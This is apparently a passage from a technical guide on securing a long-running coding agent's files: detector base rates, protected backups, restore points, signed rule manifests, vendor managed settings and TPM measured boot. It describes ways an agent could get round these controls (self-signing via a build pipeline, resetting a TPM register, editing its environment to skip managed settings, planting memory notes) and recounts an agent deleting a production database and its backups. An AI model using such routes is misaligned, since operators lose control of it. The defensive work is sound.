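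The last column of the table shows what share of alarms would be real if one session in 1,000 were bad.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Normal runs flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 | 0.18% |
| Falco | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 | 0.22% |
| STIDE | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 | 0.10% |
| Size and timing, fitted to each workload | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 | 0.31% |
| Decision tree | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 | 0.54% |

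STIDE caught everything because it flagged nearly every run, including 26 of the 28 normal runs in which no self-state changed. AIDE flagged all 32 normal runs that changed self-state and none of the other 28, so it detected changes very well but could not tell whether they were wanted.

The decision tree looks much better only if the attacks it never judged are left out. The size-and-timing methods work only on attacks that involve a write with a measurable size, which excludes deletions and permission changes and leaves 23 of the 55. If the other 32 count as missed, the tree caught 15 of 55, or 27%. The last column counts them as missed for both size-and-timing detectors.

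The low percentages in that column follow from Bayes' theorem. Let $r$ be the share of sessions that are bad, $t$ the share of bad sessions that trigger an alarm, and $u$ the share of normal sessions that do. The probability that an alarm is real is

$$\frac{rt}{rt + (1-r)u}.$$

For AIDE, with $r = 0.001$, $t = 52/55$ and $u = 32/60$, this is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.945}{0.001 \times 0.945 + 0.999 \times 0.533} \approx 0.0018.$$

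Over 1,000 nightly runs, or nearly three years, AIDE would raise about 533 false alarms and the decision tree about 50. There would be one real attack, which AIDE would flag but the tree might well miss. If every attack were of the kind the tree can judge, 1.3% of its alarms would be real. The rate of one attack in 1,000 runs is only an assumption, but even with one in 100, only about 1.8% of AIDE's alarms and 5% of the tree's would be real.

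*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes the same calculation for a small computer network, assuming a million log entries a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusive entry would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, only about 2% would be. Axelsson expected a security officer to learn to ignore all alarms if most were false, even when there were few enough to investigate. An operator could start ignoring alarms about the maintenance agent in the same way if they keep turning out to be notes on test timings.

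The samples are too small to establish how accurate any of these detectors is. Chen and colleagues give 95% intervals of 33% to 73% for AIDE's false-alarm rate and 0% to 13% for the tree's. If one session in 1,000 is bad, a detector that catches every bad session would still need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% for half its alarms to be real. Sixty independent runs without a false alarm would show only that the rate was probably below 5%, and these 60 runs were not independent because they repeated 20 scenarios. Demonstrating a rate of 0.1% would take roughly 3,000 independent runs without a false alarm. The rates also depend on the type of work. Only 15% of the normal coding sessions changed any self-state, so AIDE would probably raise fewer false alarms for a coding agent than its overall rate suggests.

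In the first version of the study, from July 2026, Chen and colleagues were more hopeful. They concluded that a layered defence would work against most kinds of attack. It combined access controls on instructions and configuration, detection fitted to each workload for memory, and periodic backups. In the revised version, fitting the size-and-timing detector to each workload reduced false alarms from 10 to 7 of the 60 normal runs and raised the number of attacks caught from 19 to 20 of 23. Even with this improvement, detection is not enough to protect memory by itself.

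AIDE's weakness on memory becomes useful on frozen files. There, any change that the operator did not make is a finding, so the flood of legitimate updates disappears. An alarm would mean that a barrier had failed or that someone had configured it wrongly. (Comparing digests when the harness loads the files catches the same changes before they can take effect.)

### Why knowing the writer is not enough

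Linux can help an operator trace each write to its origin by recording which process wrote a file, what started that process and what it had read beforehand. Chen and colleagues compared 21 attacks in which the model saved malicious content with 21 clean runs of the same tasks. In all 42 runs, the records identified the file and attributed the write to the agent, so that attribution did not distinguish the attacks from the clean runs.

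Tracing what the agent had read before a write didn't distinguish attacks from clean runs either. In 13 of the attacks, the planted text arrived in a file, so Linux could detect any chain from reading that file to writing self-state. It detected one in 12 of the 13 attacks and in all 13 matching clean runs, because an agent that reads a document and then takes notes produces the same chain whether or not the document is malicious. In the other eight attacks, the text came in a user message or over the network, so there was no file read to trace.

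Tracing still helps once somebody knows that a note is false, because the records show when the agent wrote it and which files changed afterwards. The operator needs both facts to undo the damage.

### Keeping backups out of the agent's reach

To test recovery, Chen and colleagues took a snapshot of the agent's files, made one legitimate update, corrupted a file and restored the snapshot. They tried this with backups stored under the agent's own account and under a separate, protected principal.

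Both backups worked against ordinary corruption. When the attack also destroyed every backup it could reach, only the protected copy survived. In eight more attacks, which covered different kinds of file and operation, restoring from protected storage recovered the original bytes every time, and the agent passed a health check afterwards. Recovery worked even though no control had blocked the attack, but someone had to know that there was something to restore.

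A separate machine isn't enough if the agent holds credentials for it. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes how an agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, deleted the production database and its volume-level backups in a single call to the hosting provider's interface. The outage lasted 30 hours. According to the provider's version of events, given in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent had found an access token on the user's machine that was valid for the whole account. The provider recovered the data. It keeps separate offsite copies for disasters and now delays deletions through that interface by 48 hours. As in the experiment, a single credential could reach both the original and the backups, although here the データ was customer data rather than self-state.

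The maintenance agent's backup job should therefore run under a third account whose password or token is not in any file the agent can read. The job copies the agent's files after each run, and the agent's account has no permission to change or delete the copies.

### Choosing a restore point

The study supplied the correct restore point in advance. In practice, finding it is often the hard part, because a recent copy may already contain the corruption and restoring an older one discards more legitimate work.

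Suppose the backup job copies memory after every run. On night 3 the maintenance agent saves the false note about the dependency check, and the operator discovers it after night 12. The copies from nights 3 to 12 all contain the note, so the last clean copy is from night 2, and restoring it discards ten nights of observations. In general, if $c$ is the time of the first bad write, the operator wants the latest copy taken before $c$ and may lose everything the agent has learned since that copy. More frequent copies narrow the gap between the last clean copy and $c$, but they don't shorten the time between $c$ and the discovery, which accounts for nearly all of the loss here.

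If the operator knows which line is false, they can find $c$ by searching the saved versions for the line's first appearance. If they only suspect that something is wrong, the records may show when the agent first read the suspect web page or package. If neither method works, the safest choice is the last version a person reviewed, however old it is.

The agent's memory is an unreliable basis for choosing which version to restore. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) allows memory to inform the choice of recovery point only after a check against current files and evidence, because a stored claim may refer to an older version. An attacker who corrupted the memory could also have planted a note that yesterday's version was sound.

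How much a restore discards depends on the workload. Across the 236 normal sessions, Chen and colleagues found that the agent changed about one self-state object per session on average. The average was 0.15 for coding and 2.09 for operations work. Multiplying these averages by the number of sessions could overcount the changed objects, because ten sessions may all change the same file. The coding figure comes from benchmark exercises, and an agent that maintains one repository for months would probably take more notes.

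Some storage systems make the choice harder to reverse. Railway, the hosting provider in the PocketOS case, offers scheduled database backups and, as an option, recovery to any moment within an archive period. Restoring a scheduled backup keeps the replaced volume but removes every backup newer than the one restored. An agent's operator would want to copy those newer backups elsewhere first, since they hold the legitimate notes and the evidence of what happened.

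Designs such as *ChronoMem* (2026) keep a finer record. *ChronoMem* writes each memory change to an append-only log and also takes full snapshots, so a restore doesn't have to replay the whole log. It selects the version to restore based on a plain-language request. This is convenient for a user who wants to undo a conversation, but after an attack, the operator or a component outside the agent's control should choose the version.

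### Repairing what followed from a bad note

When one note is false and ninety are true, restoring all of an agent's memory to an earlier version can discard true notes along with the false one. The operator can recover the true notes from the discarded versions, but some of them may depend on the false one. For example, an agent that believed the dependency check no longer applied may also have written that a certain library "is already approved".

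*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a more selective method. It starts from a memory already known to be faulty, builds a graph of what the agent read, concluded and did, and traces everything that could have followed from the fault. It keeps any item that a trusted source independently supports, then plans the rollback and reruns only the affected steps that matter to the answer. This requires a record of which memory fed into which step. Nightly copies don't contain that record, so an operator who wants selective repair has to start logging before anything goes wrong.

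These controls don't reverse effects outside the agent's own files, such as a sent email or a published release. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep state between sessions, divides rollback into restoring stored facts, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing a completed outside action such as a payment. It finds that rollback is the rarest capability in the systems it covers, and that undoing completed outside actions is even rarer.

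*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends having a tested rollback procedure that covers the old configuration, tool versions, memory format and any migration steps. It also advises identifying irreversible actions before a change goes live and controlling them more strictly. Publishing a release is one such action for the maintenance agent, so the harness should require approval for it however well the memory backups work.

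A restore must also leave the frozen files alone. If the operator restores last month's entire folder to remove one false note, last month's rules and settings come back too, including any permissions revoked since then. Keeping separate histories for rules and memory lets the operator remove the note without reverting the rules, as an attacker's rollback would.

### A different control for each class

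Operating-system controls should block every way the agent could change a frozen file, and versions of all other files should be kept in storage it cannot reach. The maintenance agent gets its own account, and the launcher gives it no way to write to the settings, hooks, rules or acceptance tests. Files in the approval class have the same protection, and another account applies accepted changes. The agent can still write to ordinary notes, and a protected copy of them is saved after every run.

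Operators have to keep the copies for longer than a false note is likely to go unnoticed. An operator who reads the memory file once a month needs more than a month of nightly versions, or the last clean one may be gone by the time anyone looks for it.

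## Signing the rules and keeping the key away from the agent

A write barrier protects the frozen files on one machine, and only while it is configured correctly. Someone who receives a copy of those files can't use the barrier to tell whether they are the approved ones. A digital signature lets them check on any machine that has the operator's public key. That check is only as reliable as the operator's control over the private key, and an agent that runs commands all night has many chances to find a way to use that key.

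### From manifest to refusal

The operator begins with a manifest of the frozen files. For the maintenance agent it might look like this, with invented digests cut short:

```json
{
  "agent": "repo-maintenance",
  "version": 42,
  "expires": "2027-01-04T00:00:00Z",
  "order": ["managed", "project"],
  "files": {
    "rules.md": "sha256:7c1e09...",
    "settings.json": "sha256:b2d84f...",
    "hooks/check-command.sh": "sha256:05fa63...",
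    "tests/acceptance.py": "sha256:e91c7a..."
  },
  "absent": ["settings.local.json", "AGENTS.override.md"]
}
```

The same data can be written in JSON in many ways. Swapping two keys changes nothing for a program that reads the manifest, but it changes the bytes, so the signature no longer matches. The signer and the verifier therefore first convert the manifest to one canonical form, for example with the keys in alphabetical order and no optional spaces. They should also reject a manifest that gives the same key twice, because if it lists the version as both 41 and 42, one program may read the first value and another the last. A simpler option is to sign the exact bytes of the manifest file and check the signature before parsing it.

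The listed files need no canonical form, but the operator should compute their digests from the copies that the agent will load. Git can change line endings when it checks out a file, which is enough to change the digest.

The operator then signs the manifest and installs the public key with the launcher that starts the harness. Let $c(M)$ be the canonical bytes of manifest $M$, $\sigma$ the signature and $pk$ the public key. Let $v$ be the manifest's version, $v_{\text{last}}$ the highest version the launcher has accepted before, $t$ the current time and $e$ the expiry time. The launcher starts the harness only if

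$$\text{Verify}(pk, c(M), \sigma) = 1, \quad v \geq v_{\text{last}}, \quad t < e,$$

and only if every listed file $f$ has the digest given for it, $H(f) = M[f]$. It also checks that the manifest names this agent and that the files under "absent" do not exist. If any check fails, it exits and alerts the operator. A launcher that only printed a warning would leave the agent running under the changed rules until somebody read the log.

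*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) describes a similar procedure for skills. The loader rejects unknown or missing fields, looks up the signer in a list of trusted keys, checks the signature, and checks that the signer is allowed to approve that kind of skill. Any error stops the skill from loading and leaves an audit record. The loader locks the list of trusted keys before it reads any outside input, so nothing the agent reads later can add a key.

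Suppose the agent changes one line of rules.md from "ask before adding a production dependency" to "ask before removing a production dependency". The result depends on what else the agent can change.

| What the agent changes | What the launcher does |
|---|---|
| The line in rules.md | Refuses, because the digest differs from the manifest |
| The line and its digest in the manifest | Refuses, because the signature no longer matches the manifest |
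| Both, with a new signature from a key the agent made | Refuses, because the operator's public key does not verify that signature |
| All of these, plus the launcher's copy of the public key | Starts the harness |
| The line and its digest, with a new signature from the operator's key | Starts the harness |

The write barriers can stop the agent from replacing the public key, since an administrator's account can own the launcher and everything it relies on. They don't protect against an agent that can get rules signed with the operator's key.

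### What to sign besides the files

The version number guards against rollback, provided the agent cannot edit the launcher's record of the highest version accepted. The expiry date limits how long the agent can keep using a manifest that the operator has replaced. The agent's name matters when a company runs more than one agent. For example, a documentation agent might have signed settings that let it publish web pages. Without a name in the manifest, someone could copy those settings to the maintenance agent and they would verify.

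The order in which settings override one another also needs a signature, because an intact file can still be overridden by another one. Anthropic lists Claude Code's order, from highest priority to lowest, as managed settings, command-line arguments, local settings, project settings and user settings. An unsigned local file, or an argument in the command that starts the nightly run, can therefore override a signed project file. Claude Code instead merges lists of permission rules across levels, so an allow rule in the user's own file is added to the approved ones. The managed setting allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly makes the harness ignore permission rules from outside managed settings.

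Claude Code merges its main managed settings file with every JSON file in a neighbouring folder, managed-settings.d, in alphabetical order, and later files replace single values set by earlier ones. A new file in that folder can also change the policy without changing the main file's digest, so the manifest has to account for everything in the folder.

### Old versions, withheld updates and lost keys

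Software distributors have faced these problems for years. The Update Framework (TUF) is a specification for delivering updates safely even when an attacker controls a download server or has stolen some signing keys. API Evangelist lists its four roles, which sign separately: root, targets, snapshot and timestamp. An operator could map them onto the maintenance agent as follows.

| Role | What it signs | For the maintenance agent |
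|---|---|---|
| Root | Which keys each role uses and how many must sign | Three people keep keys offline, and any two can replace a key |
| Targets | The digests of the files | The operator signs the manifest |
| Snapshot | The current version of every manifest | Nobody can pair new settings with old rules |
| Timestamp | Which snapshot is the latest, with an early expiry | A server signs this every evening without a person |

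TUF clients detect a rollback by comparing version numbers with those they have already accepted. Cybersecurity Help describes a flaw in the Go implementation of TUF in which incorrect rollback checks let a remote attacker force older software on clients.

A withheld update is harder to notice because every signature on the old files is valid. Suppose the operator publishes version 43 to add a rule, and something stops the maintenance agent's machine from fetching it. Version 42 would still pass the signature check until it expires, which may be a month away. If the files also need a signed timestamp that expires after a day, the launcher won't start the agent the next night. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls these regular signatures "heartbeats" and describes them as the most controversial part of the design, since they address a fairly narrow threat. The threat is broader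 for an agent, because new rules often restrict what it can do and a program on its machine can block the download.

Signing an update can't guarantee that it arrives. An early version of The Update Framework's specification acknowledges that an attacker who controls the connection can always block updates, and aims only to ensure that the failure is noticed. For the operator, this means a broken network also stops the nightly run.

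Requiring several signatures protects against both theft and loss. Suppose a thief obtains each key with probability 5%, independently of the others. If any two of three keys must sign, the chance that the thief has enough is

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3(0.05)^2(0.95) + (0.05)^3 \approx 0.7\%.$$

If the holders instead lose keys at the same rate, the chance of having too few left to sign is also about 0.7%. Requiring both of two keys would lower the risk of theft to 0.25% but raise the risk of being unable to sign to nearly 10%. These figures assume that each key is lost or stolen independently, which isn't true if all three are on one laptop, where a thief could take them together.

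When a key goes missing, the root holders sign a new list of keys without it, and clients accept the list because enough of the old root keys signed it. If too many root keys are gone, somebody has to install a new public key on each machine by hand.

The Update Framework also advises putting little trust in keys that are online or that programs use automatically. Under the scheme in the table above, someone who stole only the timestamp key could make an old manifest look current for a while, but could not sign a new one.

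TUF protects a client against the network and the download server, but it assumes that the client itself works. This limit matters more for agents than for ordinary software. An agent runs on the client, and if it can edit the public key, the record of accepted versions or the launcher, it can defeat the checks without stealing a signing key. All of these therefore belong to the trusted base. The system clock does too, because setting it back makes an expired manifest appear valid.

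### Who can get the key to sign

The meaning of a valid signature depends on where the operator keeps the key, because the maintenance agent can use anything that will sign for it.

| Arrangement | What the agent needs for a signature | What a valid signature shows |
|---|---|---|
| Key on the agent's machine, under the agent's account | To run a command | Something on that machine wanted the change |
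| Separate signing service, unattended | To send a request that meets the service's rules | The request met those rules |
| Hardware token that requires a touch | A person to touch it | A person was present and agreed to sign something |
| Two people with separate tokens | Both people to sign | Two people agreed to sign |

Keeping the signing key in a file under the agent's own account is the weakest arrangement. A password on the file helps only until a program stores the unlocked key, after which any command run under that account can use it. Moving the file to another account is better, but only if the file's permissions stop the agent from reading it. X41 D-Sec's *Source Code Audit on The Update Framework* (2022) lists a "world-readable" private key among its findings, meaning that every account on the machine could read it. An operator who sets up a key in an afternoon can make the same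 mistake as people who build signing software.

A separate signing service keeps the key off the agent's machine, so nobody can copy it from there. But if the service signs whatever an authenticated caller submits, the agent can submit its own edit. The service is then a confused deputy, and the signature shows only that the agent wanted the change. This can happen without anyone deciding to let the agent sign. If the company's build system signs the rules whenever someone merges a change into the main branch, and the maintenance agent has permission to merge, every rule change it merges gets the operator's valid signature.

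A signing service is useful when it has information or rules that the agent can't influence. It could refuse any change to the frozen files unless a different account has approved those exact bytes, and keep its own log of requests.

A hardware token keeps the key in a separate device and can require a person to touch it for every signature, so that the agent can't sign alone. But most tokens can't display the file being signed. If the operator reviews the new rules on the agent's machine and then touches the token, a program on that machine could have the token sign a different file. The operator should copy the proposed files to another machine, compare them with the last signed version and sign them there.

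Two signers reduce the risk that one person makes a mistake or gives in to a persuasive request, but they add little protection if the second person signs because the first one did. Metere expects people under load to approve every prompt, which would make any human check a formality. Automatic approval is less likely when signing the frozen files than when approving tool calls, because the operator might change the rules twice a month while the agent makes hundreds of calls a night. For the same reason, signing suits the frozen files but not the memory file, whose notes change every night. For the maintenance agent, one operator with a token on a separate machine is a reasonable minimum, and a second signer is worth adding for changes that widen the agent's authority.

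### Settings delivered from a central server

Most companies use the managed settings that come with the product instead of building any of this themselves. These settings let an administrator set permissions for many machines at once.

Claude Code can receive managed settings from four sources, which Anthropic ranks from highest to lowest: its servers or a company gateway, device-management policies, files in a system folder, and a Windows registry entry that the user can edit. By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that contains any policy and ignores most of what the others contain. If the operator puts a deny list in /etc/claude-code/managed-settings.json and a colleague later sends one unrelated setting from the web console, the deny list stops applying. Claude Code shows no warning, although its status command names the skipped source. Administrators can merge the sources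 instead.

Server-delivered settings depend on a local cache. According to Anthropic's *Server-managed settings*, the harness normally applies most of the cached copy at startup, fetches a fresh one in the background and checks again every hour. An edit to the cache lasts until the next successful fetch, so an altered copy could apply briefly at startup. If a machine has no cache and the fetch fails, the session normally runs without these settings.

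An administrator can close that gap with forceRemoteSettingsRefresh, which makes the harness exit unless it gets a fresh copy. The harness stores this option in the same cache, so it is safer to set it in the system file, which the agent's account can't edit.

But some sessions never fetch the settings, and they start without waiting even when the option is on. This happens if the shell sets a different address for Anthropic's service, so an agent that can edit the environment of its next run could turn the policy off. It also happens when a job uses an API key from Anthropic's developer console, as a nightly agent easily could, because the key belongs to a different organisation from the one that holds the settings. Anthropic calls server-managed settings "a client-side control, not a security boundary" and recommends device-managed settings for stronger enforcement.

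The system file is therefore the better route for the maintenance agent, but it can fail in ways an operator might not expect. According to Anthropic, Claude Code refuses to start if the file isn't valid JSON, but starts without the policy if the file is missing or the operating system denies it permission to read the file. An administrator who tried to protect the file by making it readable only by the administrator's account would switch the policy off. A launcher that checks a signed manifest would refuse to start the agent if the file were missing or unreadable.

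Changes can also arrive late in a long session. Most take effect within the hour, but some wait for the next launch, and Anthropic warns that a session left open for weeks can lag behind. The maintenance agent exits every morning, so it can lag by one night at most.

Codex reads its requirements from requirements.toml. According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, this file can come from OpenAI's service, from device management on a Mac or from a system folder. If two sources set the same field, the one earlier in that order takes precedence, and later sources fill in only what is still unset, so one unrelated setting can't displace a whole deny list. If a user's own setting conflicts with a requirement, Codex switches to a permitted value and notifies the user. OpenAI uses the file for its own staff to keep Codex inside the sandbox and limit web searches to cached results, according to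 its *Running Codex safely*.

When Codex downloads requirements, it stores them in a signed cache entry and ignores the entry if it has expired, is corrupted or belongs to another user. The signature protects against casual edits, but the key that creates and checks it is built into the Codex program, so anyone who extracts the key can forge an entry. OpenAI describes the arrangement as best effort, meaning that Codex continues without the downloaded requirements if the download fails and there is no valid cache. Some versions of the command-line program have refused to start instead, so an operator should disconnect the network and see what the installed version does.

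| Route | What keeps the agent from changing the policy | Is the policy signed? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, from Anthropic's servers | Only certain account roles can edit it, and each fetch replaces the cache | No signature documented |
| Claude Code, system file | File ownership | No signature documented |
| Codex, from OpenAI's service | Only administrators can edit it, and Codex checks the cache | Cache only, with a key inside the program |
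| Codex, system file | File ownership | No signature documented |

None of these routes gives an outsider a file signed with the operator's own key. They also cover less than the manifest does. Claude Code can deliver written rules along with permissions, but neither product's managed settings include the acceptance tests. Codex can require a particular hook, but OpenAI leaves the company to install the script that the hook runs, so the company has to protect that script from edits too. On a single machine, a system file owned by an administrator still provides most of the protection. The signature is worth adding when the operator runs several machines, wants to detect a failed barrier, or has to show somebody else which rules were approved.

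### What a signature on a skill proves

Skills are harder to trust than settings, because many come from outside and contain code. Metere argues that a signature shows only that some signer endorsed the skill at some point, not that the skill does what its manifest declares. A signed program can be malware, and a signed skill can contain instructions that mislead the model in every session. Metere therefore treats every skill as untrusted code until someone has verified it, even if its signature is valid.

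In this scheme, each skill has one of four verification levels. While an "unverified" skill is active, a person has to approve every action that the harness can't undo. For a "declared" skill, a trusted signer has examined the contents and attests that its effects stay within a stated list, so the harness stops asking about actions on that list. A "tested" skill has also passed a trial with agents prompted to be destructive. The "formal" level requires a machine-checked proof, which Metere calls aspirational. The levels are meant to save people's attention for skills that nobody has checked.

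The trial compares what changed in a set of files with the log of approved and completed actions, and the two must match exactly. In 27,000 simulated runs, the comparison caught every fault that Metere introduced and raised no false alarms. It was designed to detect these faults, such as an unlogged write or a write to the wrong file, so the result shows that the check works as specified, not that a skill that passes is safe. The comparison ignores the content of what a skill writes, so, as Metere acknowledges, a skill with permission to write to a file could put malicious content there and still pass.

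Signatures are still useful, because the higher levels also depend on them. A "declared" skill is trustworthy because a known signer says they examined it, and the signature ties that statement to the skill's exact bytes. The argument shows that a signature is worth as much as the work the signer did before signing, and that the manifest should describe that work.

Even a signature with no review behind it can narrow down who could have introduced a fault. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, describes OpenClaw's marketplace, which required no signing or formal review. Security researchers found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 then listed, and 335 of them came from a single campaign. If the attackers had signed all 335 with one key, discovering one skill would have been enough to block the rest. But they could have created a new key for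 each skill, and then the signatures would not have linked the skills to each other. Signatures therefore help trace a fault only when keys are hard to get or the operator accepts a short list of signers. An operator who loaded only skills signed by the company's own reviewers would have loaded none of the 335 unless a reviewer approved one.

Checking a skill's contents doesn't remove the need to know where it came from. Bhardwaj's analysis tool flagged none of the 270 harmless test skills, but its overall score implies that it missed 20 of the 270 malicious ones. Bhardwaj treats signing as one indicator of trustworthiness, alongside a skill's behaviour, its history and its standing among users.

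Knowing a skill's origin helps least when the agent writes the skill itself. Metere counts this case among the threats because an agent misled by something it read can write a harmful skill even if no author on the marketplace is malicious. If the maintenance agent signs its own release procedure, the signature shows only that a fault came from the agent or from something it read. Giving the agent its own key is still worthwhile because it distinguishes the agent's work from the operator's. Metere's list of trusted keys limits what each signer may approve. With such a limit, the harness could accept the agent's signature on a draft skill but refuse to load the skill until a reviewer has signed it too.

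## Measuring the files at startup

The launcher that checks the signed manifest is also a file on disk, and the signatures protect nothing if the agent can replace the launcher. The operator could add another program to check the launcher, but that program would need checking too. Computers have the same problem at startup, and their makers solve it with hardware.

### From the firmware to the launcher

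A computer starts in stages. Firmware built into the machine loads a boot loader, the boot loader loads the kernel, and the kernel starts everything else. In measured boot, each stage computes the digest of the next one before running it and sends that digest, called a measurement, to the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The TPM is a protected component, often a separate chip, with its own keys and registers.

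Programs can't write a value of their choice into a register. They can only ask the TPM to combine a new measurement $m$ with the value already there:

$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

The bars mean that the TPM joins the two values end to end before hashing them. If the register starts at zero, three files with measurements $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$ give

$$R_1 = H(0 \,\|\, m_1), \quad R_2 = H(R_1 \,\|\, m_2), \quad R_3 = H(R_2 \,\|\, m_3).$$

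To keep the numbers small, this example replaces the hash function with a toy rule that multiplies the old value by 7, adds the measurement and keeps the last two digits. The launcher, harness and settings have the measurements 12, 45 and 30.

| Step | Launcher, harness, settings | Harness, launcher, settings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 × 7 + 12 = 12 | 0 × 7 + 45 = 45 |
| 2 | 12 × 7 + 45 = 129, keep 29 | 45 × 7 + 12 = 327, keep 27 |
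| 3 | 29 × 7 + 30 = 233, keep 33 | 27 × 7 + 30 = 219, keep 19 |

The same files give 33 in one order and 19 in the other, whereas a register that only added the measurements would give the same total for both. The order matters because a file that loads later can override an earlier one.

Suppose someone has tampered with the launcher, so that its measurement is 13 instead of 12. The kernel records the 13 before the launcher runs, so the launcher can't prevent the entry. It could try to hide it by reporting a false measurement for the harness. Under the toy rule this is easy, because 13 × 7 + 38 is also 129, so reporting 38 instead of 45 brings the register back to 29. With SHA-256, it is infeasible for the launcher to find a value $x$ for which $H(R_1' \,\|\, x) = R_2$, where $R_1'$ is the register after the bad entry.

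The final register value doesn't show which files went into it, so the boot stages also write their measurements to an ordinary log. Anyone can run the log through the formula and compare the result with the register. If someone has edited the log, the two won't match.

strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events*, part of the documentation for a program that secures network connections, lists registers 8 to 15 as reserved for the operating system, 16 for debugging and 23 for applications. Register 23 is a poor choice for a harness, despite being meant for applications, because programs can reset it without restarting the machine. An agent with access to the TPM could therefore reset it and enter the approved measurements. Registers 8 to 15 return to zero only when the machine restarts. If the machine stays on for a month, thirty nightly launches extend the same register, and its value depends on the number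 of runs. The operator can restart the machine before each run, start a fresh virtual machine every night, or check the log instead of expecting one fixed value.

Nothing measures the very first piece of firmware. It belongs to the trusted base, along with the TPM.

### Recording, refusing and withholding

Measured boot never prevents a machine from starting, even if the kernel has been tampered with. It records the tampered kernel's digest, which is useful only if somebody compares it with the correct one.

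In secure boot, each stage checks the next one's signature and won't run it if the check fails. This protects the machine without anyone reading a log, but secure boot accepts any validly signed version, including an old one with a known flaw, unless the machine also keeps a list of versions to reject.

Sealing ties a secret to the measurements by having the TPM encrypt it and release it only when chosen registers hold chosen values. The operator of the maintenance agent could seal the token that lets it push code to the repository. If someone replaced the launcher, the machine would still start and the harness might still run, but the TPM wouldn't release the token, so the agent couldn't push code.

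Sealing needs upkeep because a legitimate kernel update also changes the registers. The operator has to seal the token again for the new values before restarting, or use a recovery copy. Sealing also doesn't protect the token once the TPM releases it, because the token then sits in ordinary memory. After obtaining the token, the launcher can extend the register once more so that no program started later can get the token from the TPM, but the machine then has to restart before the next nightly run.

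### Which layer measures which file

Li and colleagues compare the files that an agent loads at startup with an operating system's autostart entries, the list of programs that run at every boot. Measured startup treats these files as part of the boot sequence. For the maintenance agent, it could work like this:

| Item | What computes the digest | What happens on a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Boot loader and kernel | The stage before each | Secure boot refuses, or measured boot records it |
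| Launcher and the operator's public key | Kernel | The TPM withholds the repository token |
| Harness program and plugins | Launcher | The launcher exits and alerts the operator |
| Rules, settings, hooks and acceptance tests | Launcher | The same |
| Skills | Launcher at startup, harness again at each use | The harness leaves out the skill and alerts the operator |
| Model identifier | Launcher, as part of the settings | The launcher exits |
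| Memory | Launcher | The run starts, and the launcher records the digest |

Linux has an optional feature that measures programs before they run and extends a TPM register with the results, so the kernel's part of the measurement requires no new software.

Refusing to start is the safe choice for frozen files, but it means losing a night's work. An operator who can't accept that loss could have the launcher restore the approved files from protected storage and start from those. The launcher should first save the altered files, because they are evidence of how a barrier failed.

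The model identifier gives less assurance than the other entries, because the launcher can check only that the settings name the approved version, not which weights the vendor serves under that name.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), which describes a system for controlling agents' use of tools, reports that hashing a list of 10 tools takes about 5 microseconds and hashing a list of 100 takes about 52. A harness could repeat such a check at every tool call without a noticeable delay.

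### NemoClaw's optional lock

NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox. NVIDIA's promotional page *What's the safest way to run a self-evolving AI coding agent* (2026) lists an "immutable, hash-verified" configuration directory among the controls that the agent can't modify, and cites the product's security documentation.

That documentation, NVIDIA's *Security Best Practices*, describes a different default. The agent's account owns the configuration directory, the main configuration file and the file that holds its approved digest. Because the agent could rewrite all of these, NemoClaw still starts when the configuration file's digest differs from the approved one. A mismatch stops startup only after the operator runs "shields up", a command that makes the files read-only and transfers them to the administrator's account. The promotional page may describe an earlier release, but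 an operator who relied on it would have no enforced check.

NVIDIA recommends the "shields up" command for always-on assistants with sensitive workloads, which would include the maintenance agent. It warns that an agent with a writable directory could redirect its model requests to an attacker's server. The enforced digest covers only the main configuration file, while ordinary permissions protect the skills and hooks. The command also locks the memory folder, so it doesn't separate frozen files from writable ones. An agent that has to save notes every night would need another way to store them.

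NVIDIA's *Understand Filesystem Controls*, a preview of newer documentation, adds a list of file digests stored on the host machine, outside the sandbox. The digests catch someone with administrator rights who rewrites a locked file and then restores its permissions, which a check on permissions alone would miss. They show only that files have not changed since the lock, so a file that was already bad when the operator locked it will still match its digest. Session folders stay writable when the files are locked because the agent needs them while it runs. Li and colleagues got forged transcript entries accepted as user messages, so even a locked agent should start every run afresh.

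According to NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Runtime Uses Digest-Verified Blueprints for Tamper-Proof Agent Configurations?* (2026), NemoClaw's launcher also compares the digest of the package that builds the sandbox with the expected digest, and continues only if they match. This catches changes made to the package between publication and installation, but not changes the agent makes afterwards.

### Checks inside the agent's own process

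*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) tested startup-style checks against attacks in a simulation of eight organisations whose agents send each other requests. Before an agent's model runs, ATI checks that the model, the web-search tool's module and function name, and the digest of the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) match the approved ones.

In attack trials with five models, these checks raised the share of model swaps stopped from 0% to 100%. The share rose from 81% to 100% for tampered tools and from 27% to 100% for altered system prompts. Without the checks, an attack was stopped only if the model happened to refuse a harmful request. In a model swap, the original model had no chance to refuse, and the substitute did what it was asked.

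These results show that the comparisons work as intended, but not that they would withstand an attempt to bypass them. The checks run in the same process as the agent, so anything that controls that process could change their results. The tool check compares names, so a rewritten function that kept its name would apparently pass. ATI runs the checks only when a request first enters the federation, not again for agents the request reaches later. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge the limits on when and where the checks run, and add that their released package can't detect false reports from a compromised host.

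Each agent's files need to be measured at its own startup. If the maintenance agent handed part of a ticket to a second agent, a clean startup for the maintenance agent would not show whether the second agent's files had been changed.

### What output tests missed

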